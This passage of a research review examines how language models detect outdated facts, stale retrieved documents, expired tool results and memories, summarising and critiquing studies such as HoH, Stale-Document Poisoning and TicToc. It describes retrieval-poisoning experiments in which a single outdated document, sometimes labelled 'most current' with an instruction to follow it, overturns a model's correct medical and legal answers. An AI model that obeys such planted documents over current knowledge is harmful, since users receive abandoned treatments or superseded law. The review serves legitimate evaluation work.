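| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

The probes did worse under the control but stayed far above chance. The controlled scores are slightly inflated because each comes from the layer where the probe did best on the restricted questions. At the layers where the probes did best on the full set of questions, the controlled scores range from 0.78 to 0.93.

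The control also doesn't fully remove the effect of the date, because a holder is more likely to have changed three years after the cutoff than one year after it. Suppose every post has a 20% chance of changing hands each year, and half the questions concern the first year after the cutoff and half the third. The holder will have changed for 20% of the first group and 49% of the second. A program that used only the year would get an AUROC of 0.66. The year alone is therefore unlikely to explain a score of 0.9, but it could explain a good part of the difference between that score and 0.5.

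### Are confidence measures blind to stale answers?

Measures based on the model's output averaged between 0.49 and 0.54 on the restricted questions. One of these was semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree. Existing methods that use hidden states to estimate truth or uncertainty did little better, at 0.53 to 0.57. One of them is a small classifier normally trained to predict whether a statement is true. Training it on the change labels instead raised its average from 0.53 to 0.82, so most of the probes' advantage comes from learning the labels that the test uses.

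The paper goes too far in concluding that any method based on confidence or correctness should be structurally unable to detect change. Judging by the class counts over the whole dataset, 52% to 86% of answers to changed questions were fabricated names, depending on the model. Most answers to unchanged questions were also wrong. A measure of confidence can identify guesses, but it could not separate changed from unchanged questions in this test because the answers to both were mainly guesses.

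Users, however, need to tell outdated answers from correct ones, and the paper's figures show that entropy helps. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for fabricated answers. About 69% of stale recalls had higher entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected from an uninformative measure.

Elbadry and colleagues emphasise that flagging answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale recalls. If they took that percentile from the correct answers, as seems likely, the threshold flagged 45% of the stale recalls and 20% of the correct answers. Plotting these rates as hits against false alarms and joining the points with straight lines gives an AUROC of roughly 0.64, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on. The share missed also varied widely, from 37% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for Qwen 2.5, although Qwen's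 figure is based on only 18 answers.

The three averages leave out the obsolete-current answers, which were right at the cutoff. An average for these would matter most for checking ordinary stale answers. A model might be more certain of them because they were true most recently, or less certain because its training data contained less about them.

Entropy is also the most promising way in the paper to tell outdated answers from fabricated ones. The probes cannot do this by design, because both kinds of answer to a changed question had the same label in training. The paper states that the entropy of stale recalls overlaps with that of correct answers and not with that of fabricated ones, but the average for stale recalls is almost exactly halfway between the averages for the other two. Semantic entropy looks for disagreement among a model's answers, and *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*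 (2026) explains that such methods fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. A model that has firmly learnt a former office holder's name may well do that.

The researchers also looked for a difference between stale and fabricated answers inside the models. They measured how much each layer contributed to the name the model produced. The pattern across layers was nearly the same for both kinds of error, with an average correlation of 0.94, and in each model both peaked at the same layer. They take this to mean that a model commits to a stale name and an invented one in the same way. They may be right, but the comparison didn't include correct answers, and the layers may contribute in much the same pattern to any name.

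### Perpendicular directions

There is also a geometric argument that staleness is separate from confidence. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The researchers trained further probes to detect correctness and uncertainty, and the direction for change was almost perpendicular to both.

Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still pick up related information. If a room has two thermometers and each probe reads a different one, the probes' weights are perpendicular, yet their scores rise and fall together. The probes in this study are prone to the same effect because their training method favours using few of the available inputs. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such methods choose arbitrarily among inputs that move together.

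The trained probes for correctness and uncertainty were also nearly perpendicular to each other, although a model's confidence and accuracy are plainly related. A simpler method, which takes the difference between the average hidden states of two groups, gave strongly opposed directions for correctness and uncertainty in most models. With this method, the direction for change also overlapped with the one for uncertainty, with a cosine of 0.60 for Llama 2, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical. The paper treats this overlap as contamination from features such as unfamiliar names, which a trained probe learns to ignore.

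Another experiment provides better evidence. Removing ten directions associated with uncertainty from the hidden states and retraining the probe for change moved its AUROC by no more than 0.007. Removing ten directions for correctness moved it by at most 0.013. The probes evidently don't need the information in those directions. Measures of confidence still contain some information about outdated answers, as the entropy figures show.

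### How could a model register a change that it never read about?

A model cannot have read about events that happened after its training text was written, so the probes must be detecting something that was available earlier and correlates with later change. One candidate is distance from the cutoff, which the calendar control only partly accounts for. Another is how often a post is likely to change hands, since a model may have learnt that some posts get a new holder every year or two while others stay with one person for decades.

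Earlier research makes turnover a plausible explanation. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes on six models with 7 billion parameters to separate changeable facts from permanent ones. On kinds of fact that were not in the probes' training data, the probes were right 74% to 89% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for a classifier that saw only the wording of the question. The models' hidden states therefore contained some general information about which facts change. The models were also less confident about changeable facts. Llama 2 gave the first word of its answer an average probability of 0.55 on permanent facts with a single answer and 0.28 on changeable ones.

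*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that a model trained on text with dates attached became less certain as the questions moved further into the future, especially about facts that change often. A baseline model stayed equally confident throughout. The test had only 86 questions, but it shows that a model can become less certain about the facts most likely to change, even without information about a specific change.

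Information about how often posts typically change hands would help a lot in the test by Elbadry and colleagues. Suppose that half the posts in a dataset have a 10% chance of changing hands within the period and half have a 70% chance. A program that predicted turnover only from which half a post was in would get an AUROC of 0.81, close to the probes' lowest scores. A model may also have information about scheduled elections and term limits, which would improve the predictions further.

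A model could sometimes know of a change before it happens. Indonesia elected Prabowo Subianto president in February 2024, but he did not take office until October. A model trained on text up to June 2024 could have read that he would be the next president.

A model could also have real knowledge of a change if the study has its cutoff wrong. The study relies on a single cutoff date for each model, but Pęzik and colleagues found that many models have several partial cutoffs. For Qwen 2.5 it uses June 2024, but *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) lists that model's exact cutoff as unavailable. If Qwen's training text ran later than June, it may have included some of the changes. The June 2024 date for Gemma 2 is probably too late, because Google released the model that month and must have finished collecting the text earlier. Some posts that changed hands after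 Gemma's real cutoff would then count as unchanged. This may be one reason the probes did worst on the three models with a June 2024 date.

### The same question put to two models

Elbadry and colleagues' main evidence that the probes measure what a model knows comes from an experiment on posts that changed hands between the cutoffs of two models. They gave both models identical prompts and scored each model's hidden states with its own probe. For example, Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, after Llama 2's cutoff and before Mistral's, so a question about the prime minister in 2023 is a changed one for Llama 2 but an unchanged one for Mistral. Between these two models, the probability that Llama 2 had the higher score was 99.8%. In every pair that the paper reports, the model with the earlier cutoff scored higher at least 97.5% of the time. They argue that this rules out every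 explanation based on the question, since the question was the same.

The two probes scored the same question but were trained on different labels. Llama 2's labels often marked questions about 2023 as changed, while Mistral's rarely did because that model's cutoff fell in September 2023. If two simple text classifiers were trained on the text of the questions alone, one with each set of labels, the one with Llama 2's labels would also tend to give the 2023 question a higher score, even though neither used a language model.

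A second possible problem is that the experiment tested the probes on questions they had been trained on. By the class counts, about 960 questions in the whole dataset count as changed for Llama 2 and unchanged for Qwen 2.5, and the comparison of these two models used 985. It therefore seems to have used nearly every such question, including those the researchers had trained the probes on. Unless they held each question out in turn, the probes had already learnt the labels they were tested on. That would explain why the results are much cleaner than the AUROC of 0.85 that Qwen's probe achieved on new questions.

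The controls therefore don't establish what the probes measure. The simplest missing check is a classifier given only the post, the country and the year. If it matched the probes, the hidden states would add nothing beyond the question itself. Another good test would use sudden changes, such as the death of Iran's president, Ebrahim Raisi, in a helicopter crash in May 2024, which no text from 2023 could have revealed. If Llama 3.1's probe scored posts that changed hands this way no higher than similar posts whose holders stayed, it would be forecasting turnover. Higher scores would suggest that the model was trained on newer text than its cutoff implies.

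A score that forecasts turnover would still be useful. A chatbot that searched whenever the score was high would catch many stale answers, even if the model had no knowledge of the change. But a developer could get some of the same benefit from a classifier that reads only the question, such as EG-E5, which Pletenev and colleagues trained on their permanent and changeable questions.

### Whether the models use the signal

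A probe can extract information that a model never uses, and *When Context Changes* (2026) gives this caution about its own probes. To test whether the models use the information, Elbadry and colleagues removed a direction from the hidden states and checked whether the answers changed. None of Llama 2's 300 answers changed, compared with 4% for Gemma 2 2B and 8% to 9% for Mistral and Llama 3.1. Among stale recalls alone, between 0% and 9% changed. These models apparently make little use of the direction when they answer.

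The result is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers removed the direction given by the difference between the average hidden states for stale recalls and for correct answers about heads of government, rather than the direction the probe had learnt. Other directions could carry similar information, and the models might still use them.

Adding a large amount of the same direction had a clearer effect. In all five models tested, it lowered the outdated name's score and kept or raised the current holder's score. But the researchers saw a similar shift with correct and fabricated answers, so they conclude that the direction reflects competition between several possible office holders rather than staleness itself. This fits the turnover explanation, because a post with frequent turnover has more names associated with it.

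As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the study on larger models, and *MuLan* leaves open whether its result would hold for the most capable ones. The closest independent work is by Ahmed and colleagues, who swapped hidden states between prompts in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The swaps changed the models' preferred answers, but the prompts stated when the old information stopped applying. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated other parts of *MuLan* on models with up to 12 billion parameters, but not its probes. Outside researchers cannot read the hidden states of Claude or GPT models, so the developers would have to run a test at that scale.

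## Whether models notice that a retrieved document is outdated (HoH and the stale-document experiments)

Retrieval can correct a model whose knowledge is out of date, but the retrieved documents can be outdated too. An old web page may lead a model to recommend a treatment that doctors have abandoned, even when the model's own knowledge is current. A model with old knowledge may also reject a new page that contradicts it. The two main studies of outdated documents found that models were often misled by old documents and rarely rejected new ones, although most of the prompts pushed the models to rely on the documents.

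### Two versions of the same article

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find facts that had changed. A program listed about 3.7 million pairs of sentences that differed between one copy and the next. Simple rules and a small trained classifier discarded the pairs that differed only in wording. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a question for each remaining pair, with one answer from each version. For instance, when the basketball player Russell Westbrook changed teams, "Denver Nuggets" became the current answer and "Los Angeles Clippers" the outdated one. The benchmark has 96,124 such questions.

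A Wikipedia edit that corrects a mistake looks the same as one that records a real change, such as a transfer. The benchmark's quality checks don't cover whether the old answer was ever true, so some of its "outdated" answers may never have been correct.

The researchers also built a mock search engine that holds current and past versions of the articles. When it ranked documents only by how well their words matched the question, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Penalizing older documents in the ranking reduced the figure for outdated documents to 50%, but it also reduced the figure for current documents to 70%.

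Since search lets so many outdated passages through, much depends on the model that reads them. In the next test, every prompt contained a passage with the current answer and an irrelevant passage on a similar subject. The researchers then added the outdated passage. Models could reply "Unsure", which accounts for the answers missing from this table:

| Model | Right, without outdated passage | Right, with it | Wrong, without it | Wrong, with it |
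|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

Extra irrelevant passages did much less harm. Llama 70B still got 93% right with six of them.

Every passage in these prompts carried the date of its last change, and the prompt gave today's date and asked for the most up-to-date answer. HoH therefore doesn't show how much worse the models would do without dates. But the effect of passage order gives some idea of how well the models used the dates, since a model that relied on them would do equally well in either order. With just the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama 70B got 90% right when the newer one came first and 75% when it came second. Qwen 7B did better when the newer one came second, with 70% right compared with 42% when it came first.

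The models did worst when the outdated passage was the only relevant one. With no documents, Llama 70B answered 29% of the questions wrong and mostly replied "Unsure". With an outdated passage and an irrelevant one, it was wrong 83% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this dangerous overconfidence, which seems harsh because many of the outdated passages were only a few months old, and most facts on a page of that age are still true. As in EvolveBench, the scoring gave no credit for an old answer with a warning, and the models were told to use as few words as possible.

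The researchers also gave each model both passages and asked it to judge, separately, whether the current answer and the outdated answer were up to date. Llama 70B answered 93% of questions correctly when it had judged both answers correctly, but only 52% when it had rejected both as out of date. Ouyang and colleagues are puzzled that a model can recognise outdated information and still use it. However, a model that rejects both answers may be rejecting whatever it is shown, without recognising which one is outdated.

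### One old document against a correct answer

HoH mostly concerns facts that the models didn't know. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed and colleagues asked a model each question without a document, kept the ones it got right, and asked those again with a single outdated document, so that any new error comes from the document. They call an answer "poisoned" if it is no longer correct. The questions are based on 317 reversals collected from official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

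The documents are very short. In the most neutral version, the model reads only that this is retrieved documentation from a certain year, followed by the old recommendation. In the strongest version, a label calls the document the "most current" one, and the prompt tells the model to follow it if it conflicts with prior knowledge. The share of correct answers that each version overturned was:

| Subject | Qwen 2.5 7B, neutral | Qwen 2.5 7B, told to follow | Llama 3.1 8B, neutral | Llama 3.1 8B, told to follow |
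|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36% | 76% | 30% | 66% |
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% |

Larger models were no safer. When told to follow the document, Llama 3.1 70B abandoned 91% of its correct medical answers. GPT-5.5, presumably given the same instruction, abandoned 74 of 83 (89%).

The neutral figures are a better guide to ordinary use, because a model that follows the document after being told to is partly just obeying. Without that instruction, the false label alone raised Qwen's rate on medical questions from 36% to 60%. The label made no detectable difference once the model had been told to follow the document, and Ahmed and colleagues write that it doesn't cause the effect. Real search results also contain far more context than a one-line recommendation, which could help a model or mislead it further.

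Models rarely made the opposite error of rejecting a new document. Without documents, the open models in the Qwen and Llama families missed a quarter or more of the medical reversals. When given the current recommendation, they gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions. But that test used the instruction to follow the document, so it doesn't show how often a model would reject a new document under a neutral prompt.

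The researchers also asked models directly whether the medical recommendations were outdated. Given the date of the source and today's date, Qwen 7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated recommendations "uncertain" and 86 of the 87 current ones "current". It may have relied only on the dates, since the outdated sources were presumably older. Llama 8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations "superseded", but also 39 of the current ones. These labels had little effect on the models' answers. Qwen labelled the outdated recommendation "uncertain" for 49 of the questions it could answer without a document, yet it got 36 of those 49 wrong when told to follow the document. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so the model could not see its labels when answering.

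### Telling a model when a document expires

An outdated document and its replacement differ in content as well as date. To separate the two, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, keeping the old document, the question and the answer options fixed. The document was still valid on the earlier date but had expired by the later one, so a model that takes the date into account should switch from the old answer to the new one.

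When the prompt gave only the dates, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new recommendation in 6 of the 50 reversals and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50. Llama switched in 47 when that information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models improved much less.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can apply an explicit expiry date but don't reliably infer one from ordinary dates. Applying an expiry date only requires comparing two dates, whereas inferring one requires knowing that the recommendation changed and roughly when, because nothing in a 2015 guideline shows that it was withdrawn in 2020. Missing knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the failures, since the same two models had answered 70% and 74% of the medical questions correctly without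 documents. But the near-perfect results cover only the easier task of applying a known expiry date, which is what Gilda and Gilda's framework does.

The internal analysis also used prompts that stated the expiry date. The researchers took two prompts that differed only in the question's date and copied the hidden state at the date's position from one into the other. In Qwen 72B, this shifted the gap between the two answers' scores by 23.08, compared with 23.07 from changing the date in the text. The close match is unsurprising because they swapped the hidden state at the first layer, where it still mostly reflects the words themselves.

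The date began to affect the choice of answer in the middle and later layers, partly through attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. The researchers identified the most influential heads on ten questions and tested them on ten others. The same heads also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. In one layer of Llama 70B, they accounted for 39% of the effect on the expiry questions, 36% on date comparisons and 35% on the number task. The models therefore seem to handle an expiry date with a general mechanism for comparing quantities. This doesn't explain how a model might notice an expired document when nobody has supplied the date.

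### Ranking documents by age

The other remedy in *Stale-Document Poisoning* tries to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. A program ranks each document *d* for a question *q* by

$$s(d,q)=0.5\,\text{similarity}(d,q)+0.5\,r(d)+0.1\,I(d)$$

where *r* is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest is 0 and the newest 1, and *I* is 1 if the text explicitly mentions that something has been superseded. Each set had one current document and two outdated ones.

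With accurate dates, this ranking lowered the share of overturned answers in law from 64% to 54% for Qwen 7B and from 70% to 61% for GPT-4o. In medicine, the share fell from 61% to 56% for Qwen 7B and from 62% to 53% for GPT-4o. The models still lost more than half of their correct answers. Without dates, the changes were small, and one was for the worse. With incorrect dates, the program never chose the current document.

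Age is a crude way to rank articles even when the dates are right. *Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested several rankings on 897 questions about the news. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 45.0% correctly when the ranking used similarity alone and 38.1% when it favoured the newest articles. It did best, at 48.8%, when the ranking favoured articles published close to the date each question was about.

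*Chronofy* also gives each kind of fact its own rate of decay, which is more sensible than using a single time window for all evidence. In hospital records from 100 patients, retrieval worked best with no decay for diagnoses and the fastest decay for laboratory results.

*Chronofy* then applies the weakest-link rule, which gives an answer the score of the most decayed evidence behind it. In the news test, this score predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.479, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.556 for the model's own confidence. Syed and colleagues point out that every article in the test was relevant to its question, which left little variation in the scores, but this is still one of the few direct tests of the rule on expiring evidence.

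### A paired test for outdated documents

A model that resists an old document might be using its date, judging its content or distrusting old text in general. HoH and *Stale-Document Poisoning* both point towards a test that could separate these explanations. Suppose a medical society recommended a drug in 2015 and withdrew the recommendation in 2020, and someone asks about the drug in 2026. The following comparisons would be needed:

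| Comparison | What it isolates | HoH | *Stale-Document Poisoning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2015 passage with its date shown and hidden | Whether seeing the date makes the model more careful | No | No |
| The 2015 passage with its true date and an altered one, or with the question asked in 2017 and in 2026 | Whether the model relates the date to the change | No | Only the question's date |
| The 2015 passage and its replacement, both without dates | Whether the model judges the content | No | No |
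| The 2015 passage and another from 2015 that is still true | Blanket distrust of old text, if the model rejects both | No | No |

Ahmed and colleagues removed and falsified the documents' dates when they tested their ranking program, but in that test changing a date could also change which document the model received.

The comparison with an old passage that is still true matters because a model can do well on either benchmark by following a simple rule. In HoH, it could pass by always using the newest passage. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, a model that ignored every document would never have an answer overturned. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found such a habit when it tested whether models could choose the version of a law that applied to a case. The models scored over 70% when the newer version applied and below 25% when the older one did.

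### Internet standards that have been replaced

The study closest to the full design uses RFCs, the numbered documents that define how the Internet works. Their publisher keeps an official index of which RFC replaced which. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had models check answers to questions such as which document specified a given protocol on a given date. The model saw the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer RFC, with no statement that one replaced the other.

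In 48 cases, the answer cited an RFC that a newer one had replaced. The researchers matched each case with three correct answers. The first cited the newer RFC, which the models almost never called out of date. The second cited the old RFC as of a date before its replacement existed. The third cited a different old RFC that a newer document had updated but not replaced, so it was still in force.

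| Model | Caught the replaced RFC | Wrongly rejected the same RFC at the earlier date | Wrongly rejected an old RFC still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |

These models clearly took the date into account and did not distrust all old documents. But in a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters rejected almost every old citation regardless of the date. It would have scored very well on a test with only replaced documents.

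The models seem to have judged partly by how similar the documents looked, since every RFC they wrongly rejected had nearly the same title as the newer one. Some of these rejections are defensible, because the newer document introduced a new version of the protocol. The task was also easier than noticing an outdated document in ordinary use, because the models were always shown the newer RFC and the question always gave a date.

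Shah and colleagues then added a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, the models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 replaced RFCs, and three of the four stopped rejecting RFCs that were still in force. The researchers next deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced RFCs as in force. Gemini had caught 23 of these 24 from the texts alone, but it caught 1 with the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude from 17 to 9 and Gemma from 13 to 0.

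Trusting an official record is usually reasonable, and the models had not been told that this one had gaps. But they also did worse when the line read only "no replacement recorded", which was true. Warning them that the record was incomplete brought Gemini back to 22, GPT-5.5 to 23 and Claude to 17, but Gemma only to 5. An explicit expiry date, the remedy that worked so well for Ahmed and colleagues, helps if somebody has recorded it, but a record without one can make a model miss a change it would otherwise have caught.

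### Retracted papers and overruled decisions

Journals sometimes withdraw, or retract, published papers, usually because of errors or misconduct, but the text often remains in circulation. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched an open collection of training text for 38,422 retracted papers and found about a third of them.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) is the largest 2026 test of whether models know about retractions. Thelwall gave three open models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, well before the models' cutoffs. GPT-OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%), and a DeepSeek R1 model identified 19 (12%). The models also checked 34,070 papers that journals had not retracted,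 and made only 28 false claims of retraction in nearly 49,000 usable answers.

The models therefore had some knowledge of retractions, but not much. They often gave the wrong reason for a correct answer, and they often explained wrong answers by saying that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they had searched the text instead of recalling what they knew. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the retracted papers were famous and the others came from eight ordinary journals. Comparing the retracted papers with famous papers that are still valid would better show whether a model recognises a retraction or merely a controversy.

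Web access only partly helps AI tools recognize retracted papers. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 with five questions on each of 15 retracted papers. The questions ranged from asking for an overview of the topic to asking whether and why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 papers. Three tools made for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper. In topic overviews, the nine tools cited between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning.

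Unlike HoH, a scoring rule proposed in *Dead Science Walking* (2026) would give credit for warnings. It divides the number of retracted papers that an answer cites without a warning by the number of citations that support the answer's claims, and subtracts the result from 1. An answer with ten supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.8. Mentioning a retracted paper and explaining why nobody should rely on it would not lower the score.

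Court decisions also have an official record of when they stop being good law. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave each model the full text of the later decision and asked whether it had overruled the earlier case. GPT-5 answered yes for 75% of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 42%. Both models always rejected the impossible claim that the earlier case had overruled the later one.

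Gemini's low score came mostly from replying "unknown", which it did 131 times. When asked the open question of which cases the decision had overruled, it named them correctly for 73% of the pairs, so it could evidently find many of the overrulings that it did not confirm. GPT-5 rarely replied "unknown", but wrongly denied 55 of the overrulings.

Reading a decision that announces the change is also easier than noticing the problem from the old case alone. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) is closer to that harder task because its claims don't name the cases behind them. It contains 6,294 plain-language claims about US law, generated from Supreme Court cases and labelled supported, refuted or overruled. GPT-4o did worse with unrestricted web search than without it, often because it retrieved cases that were only loosely relevant. The overruled claims were also hard to construct. Human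 checkers accepted only 44 of the 59 they reviewed, and the final test set has 43, too few to measure precisely how well a model recognises overruled law.

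## Whether agents notice that tool results and memories have expired (TicToc and STALE)

An agent is a model that can take several steps on its own. It can call tools, which are programs that check a flight, read a calendar or book a table, and the results stay in the conversation, where the model can read them again. Many agents also save memories, which are notes about the user or the task that carry over to later conversations. Both tool results and memories can go out of date.

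Some records expire because time passes. A weather reading from this morning is of little use tonight, even if nobody reports a change. Others expire because of an event, such as a note that the user lives in Seattle, which stays true until the user moves. That could happen soon or not at all.

To catch the first kind, an agent needs to know when it made the record, what time it is and roughly how fast such things change. To catch the second, it has to recognise that something it learnt later makes the old note false, and knowing the time helps little with that. The expiry dates that Gilda and Gilda propose therefore suit weather readings much better than home addresses.

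### When to repeat a tool call

By default, a model cannot tell whether a user replied after ten seconds or ten days. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model observes tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, but not elapsed time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called TicToc to test how this affects whether a model answers from an earlier tool result or calls the tool again.

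TicToc covers 76 scenarios. The information changes slowly in 29 of them (such as airline baggage rules), changes from time to time in 25 (such as hotel availability), and can change within seconds in 22 (such as a stock exchange's order book). The researchers wrote four sample conversations for each scenario, and GPT-4o generated more on the same pattern. After filtering, 1,864 conversations remained. Each ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result, if that result still holds.

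The researchers then made three versions of each conversation, which differ only in the time that passes before the last question. The typical gaps depend on the scenario:

| How fast the information changes | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly or never | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| From time to time | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Within seconds or minutes | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

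Students and crowd workers chose among four options, scored from 0 (the agent should answer directly) to 3 (it should call the tool), with the middle two for leaning one way or the other. Each of the 5,592 versions received at least five judgements, and the researchers kept only those with an average score below 0.5 or above 2.5. That left 1,112 cases in which people wanted a call and 1,904 in which they wanted a direct answer. The paper matches each threshold to the wrong group, so the two counts may be swapped.

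Dropping the 46% of versions on which people wavered should make the test easier. But the annotators had an advantage over the models, because seeing all three versions together drew their attention to the gap. A model saw only one version, with nothing to point out the gap.

The score is balanced accuracy over the cases where people wanted a tool call and the cases where they did not, so a model that always calls, never calls or chooses at random gets 50%.

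### Relying on old results and fetching needless new ones

Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%. The researchers also tried stating the elapsed time, so that the models didn't have to subtract dates. This added at most four percentage points, so arithmetic was evidently not the main obstacle.

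Without timestamps, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.2 3B called the tool in nearly every case, even when people did not want a new call. The OpenAI and Qwen models mostly relied on the old result, including in cases where people wanted a fresh one. Adding timestamps led most models to make more calls in both groups of cases, although they should have made fewer where people did not want them.

Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar time gaps. The models may be treating the number of messages as a sign of how much time has passed, which would be unreliable because the time between messages can vary from seconds to weeks.

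The score counts both errors equally, but one can be much more harmful than the other. Suppose a wrong answer from an old result is 20 times as bad as an extra call. The agent should then call the tool whenever the chance that the result has changed exceeds 5%. Checking a train delay twice wastes only about a second, but in other TicToc scenarios the tool changes something, and the user repeats a request that has already succeeded. A second call could then make a second booking.

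Longer reasoning hardly improved the scores of the Qwen3 models. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned time, and it included a timestamp in at most about 3% of cases. The smaller models also failed to follow their own conclusions. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 61% of needless tool calls came after the model had concluded in its reasoning that it should answer directly. The figure was below 8% for models with 8 billion or more parameters.

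A general reminder in the prompt that time passes had little or no effect. A longer prompt, with examples of when to call a tool and when not to, helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models.

Further training worked better. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred of two responses more likely relative to the other. They trained five models of up to 8 billion parameters on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26, where all five improved greatly. The test scenarios were new, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. But the time gaps in training and testing came from the same few ranges, so the models may have learnt rough cut-offs that fit this dataset. Testing them with a gap of two weeks, which falls in none of the ranges, would help check this.

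### Preparing for an appointment that has passed

Newer models can know the current time and still give advice for the wrong day. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on conversations about appointments. In one, the user books a health check for May 6, and the agent's notes include instructions to fast beforehand and bring certain documents. The user returns on June 5 and asks how to plan the evening. The appointment was a month ago, and nothing in the record shows whether the user went.

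The agents had a clock tool, and when the prompt gave no date, the four models that show their reasoning used it 93% of the time. Even so, 42 of 92 answers written after such a check treated a past appointment as upcoming.

Su and colleagues examined 346 answers about past appointments in which the model had obtained the current date from the clock or the prompt. In 342 of them, the model wrote in its reasoning that the appointment had passed. Yet 120 of the 346 answers treated the appointment as upcoming, including 116 in which the model had written that it had passed.

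Nearly all of these contradictions came from two models. DeepSeek V4 Flash contradicted its reasoning in 58 of 87 answers and Qwen3.5 397B in 53 of 88, compared with 5 of 87 for hy3. DeepSeek V4 Flash's successor, V4.1 Flash, never did so in 84 answers, so the error doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of this kind of model.

These results also matter for how such tests are scored. *TIME* (2026) introduces TIMEBench, a set of 77 dialogue scenarios in which deadlines move, users return after an absence and assumptions go stale. According to Su and colleagues, TIMEBench gives credit for awareness of time in either the reasoning or the reply. Nearly all of the 346 answers would pass under that rule, including those that told the user to prepare for a health check that had been scheduled for the previous month.

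Putting the current date in the user's message reduced the number of answers with this error from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. A note that the appointment had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar pattern with documents, where large models could apply an expiry date but rarely worked one out. However, the note about the appointment may lead agents to assume that the user attended, which nobody had told them. With the note, 54% of answers contained wording associated with a completed event, which is an upper limit on this mistake because the word search also counted hedged remarks.

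The wording of the question probably contributed to the errors. Asking the agent to plan the evening in light of what it already knew invited it to use its notes, which included the user's old plan to rest "tonight" and resume preparing the next day. A plain request for evening ideas might have produced fewer mistakes.

### When a later event overturns a memory

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when an event has made a memory outdated. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an early remark by the user and a later one that makes it untrue without saying so. In half the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of the user's life affects another.

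Language models wrote the remarks and did a first round of checks, and then researchers reviewed every scenario. The two remarks appear in a history of 50 conversations totaling about 150,000 tokens. The other conversations cover unrelated topics, and the researchers filtered out any that might confirm or contradict the fact in question.

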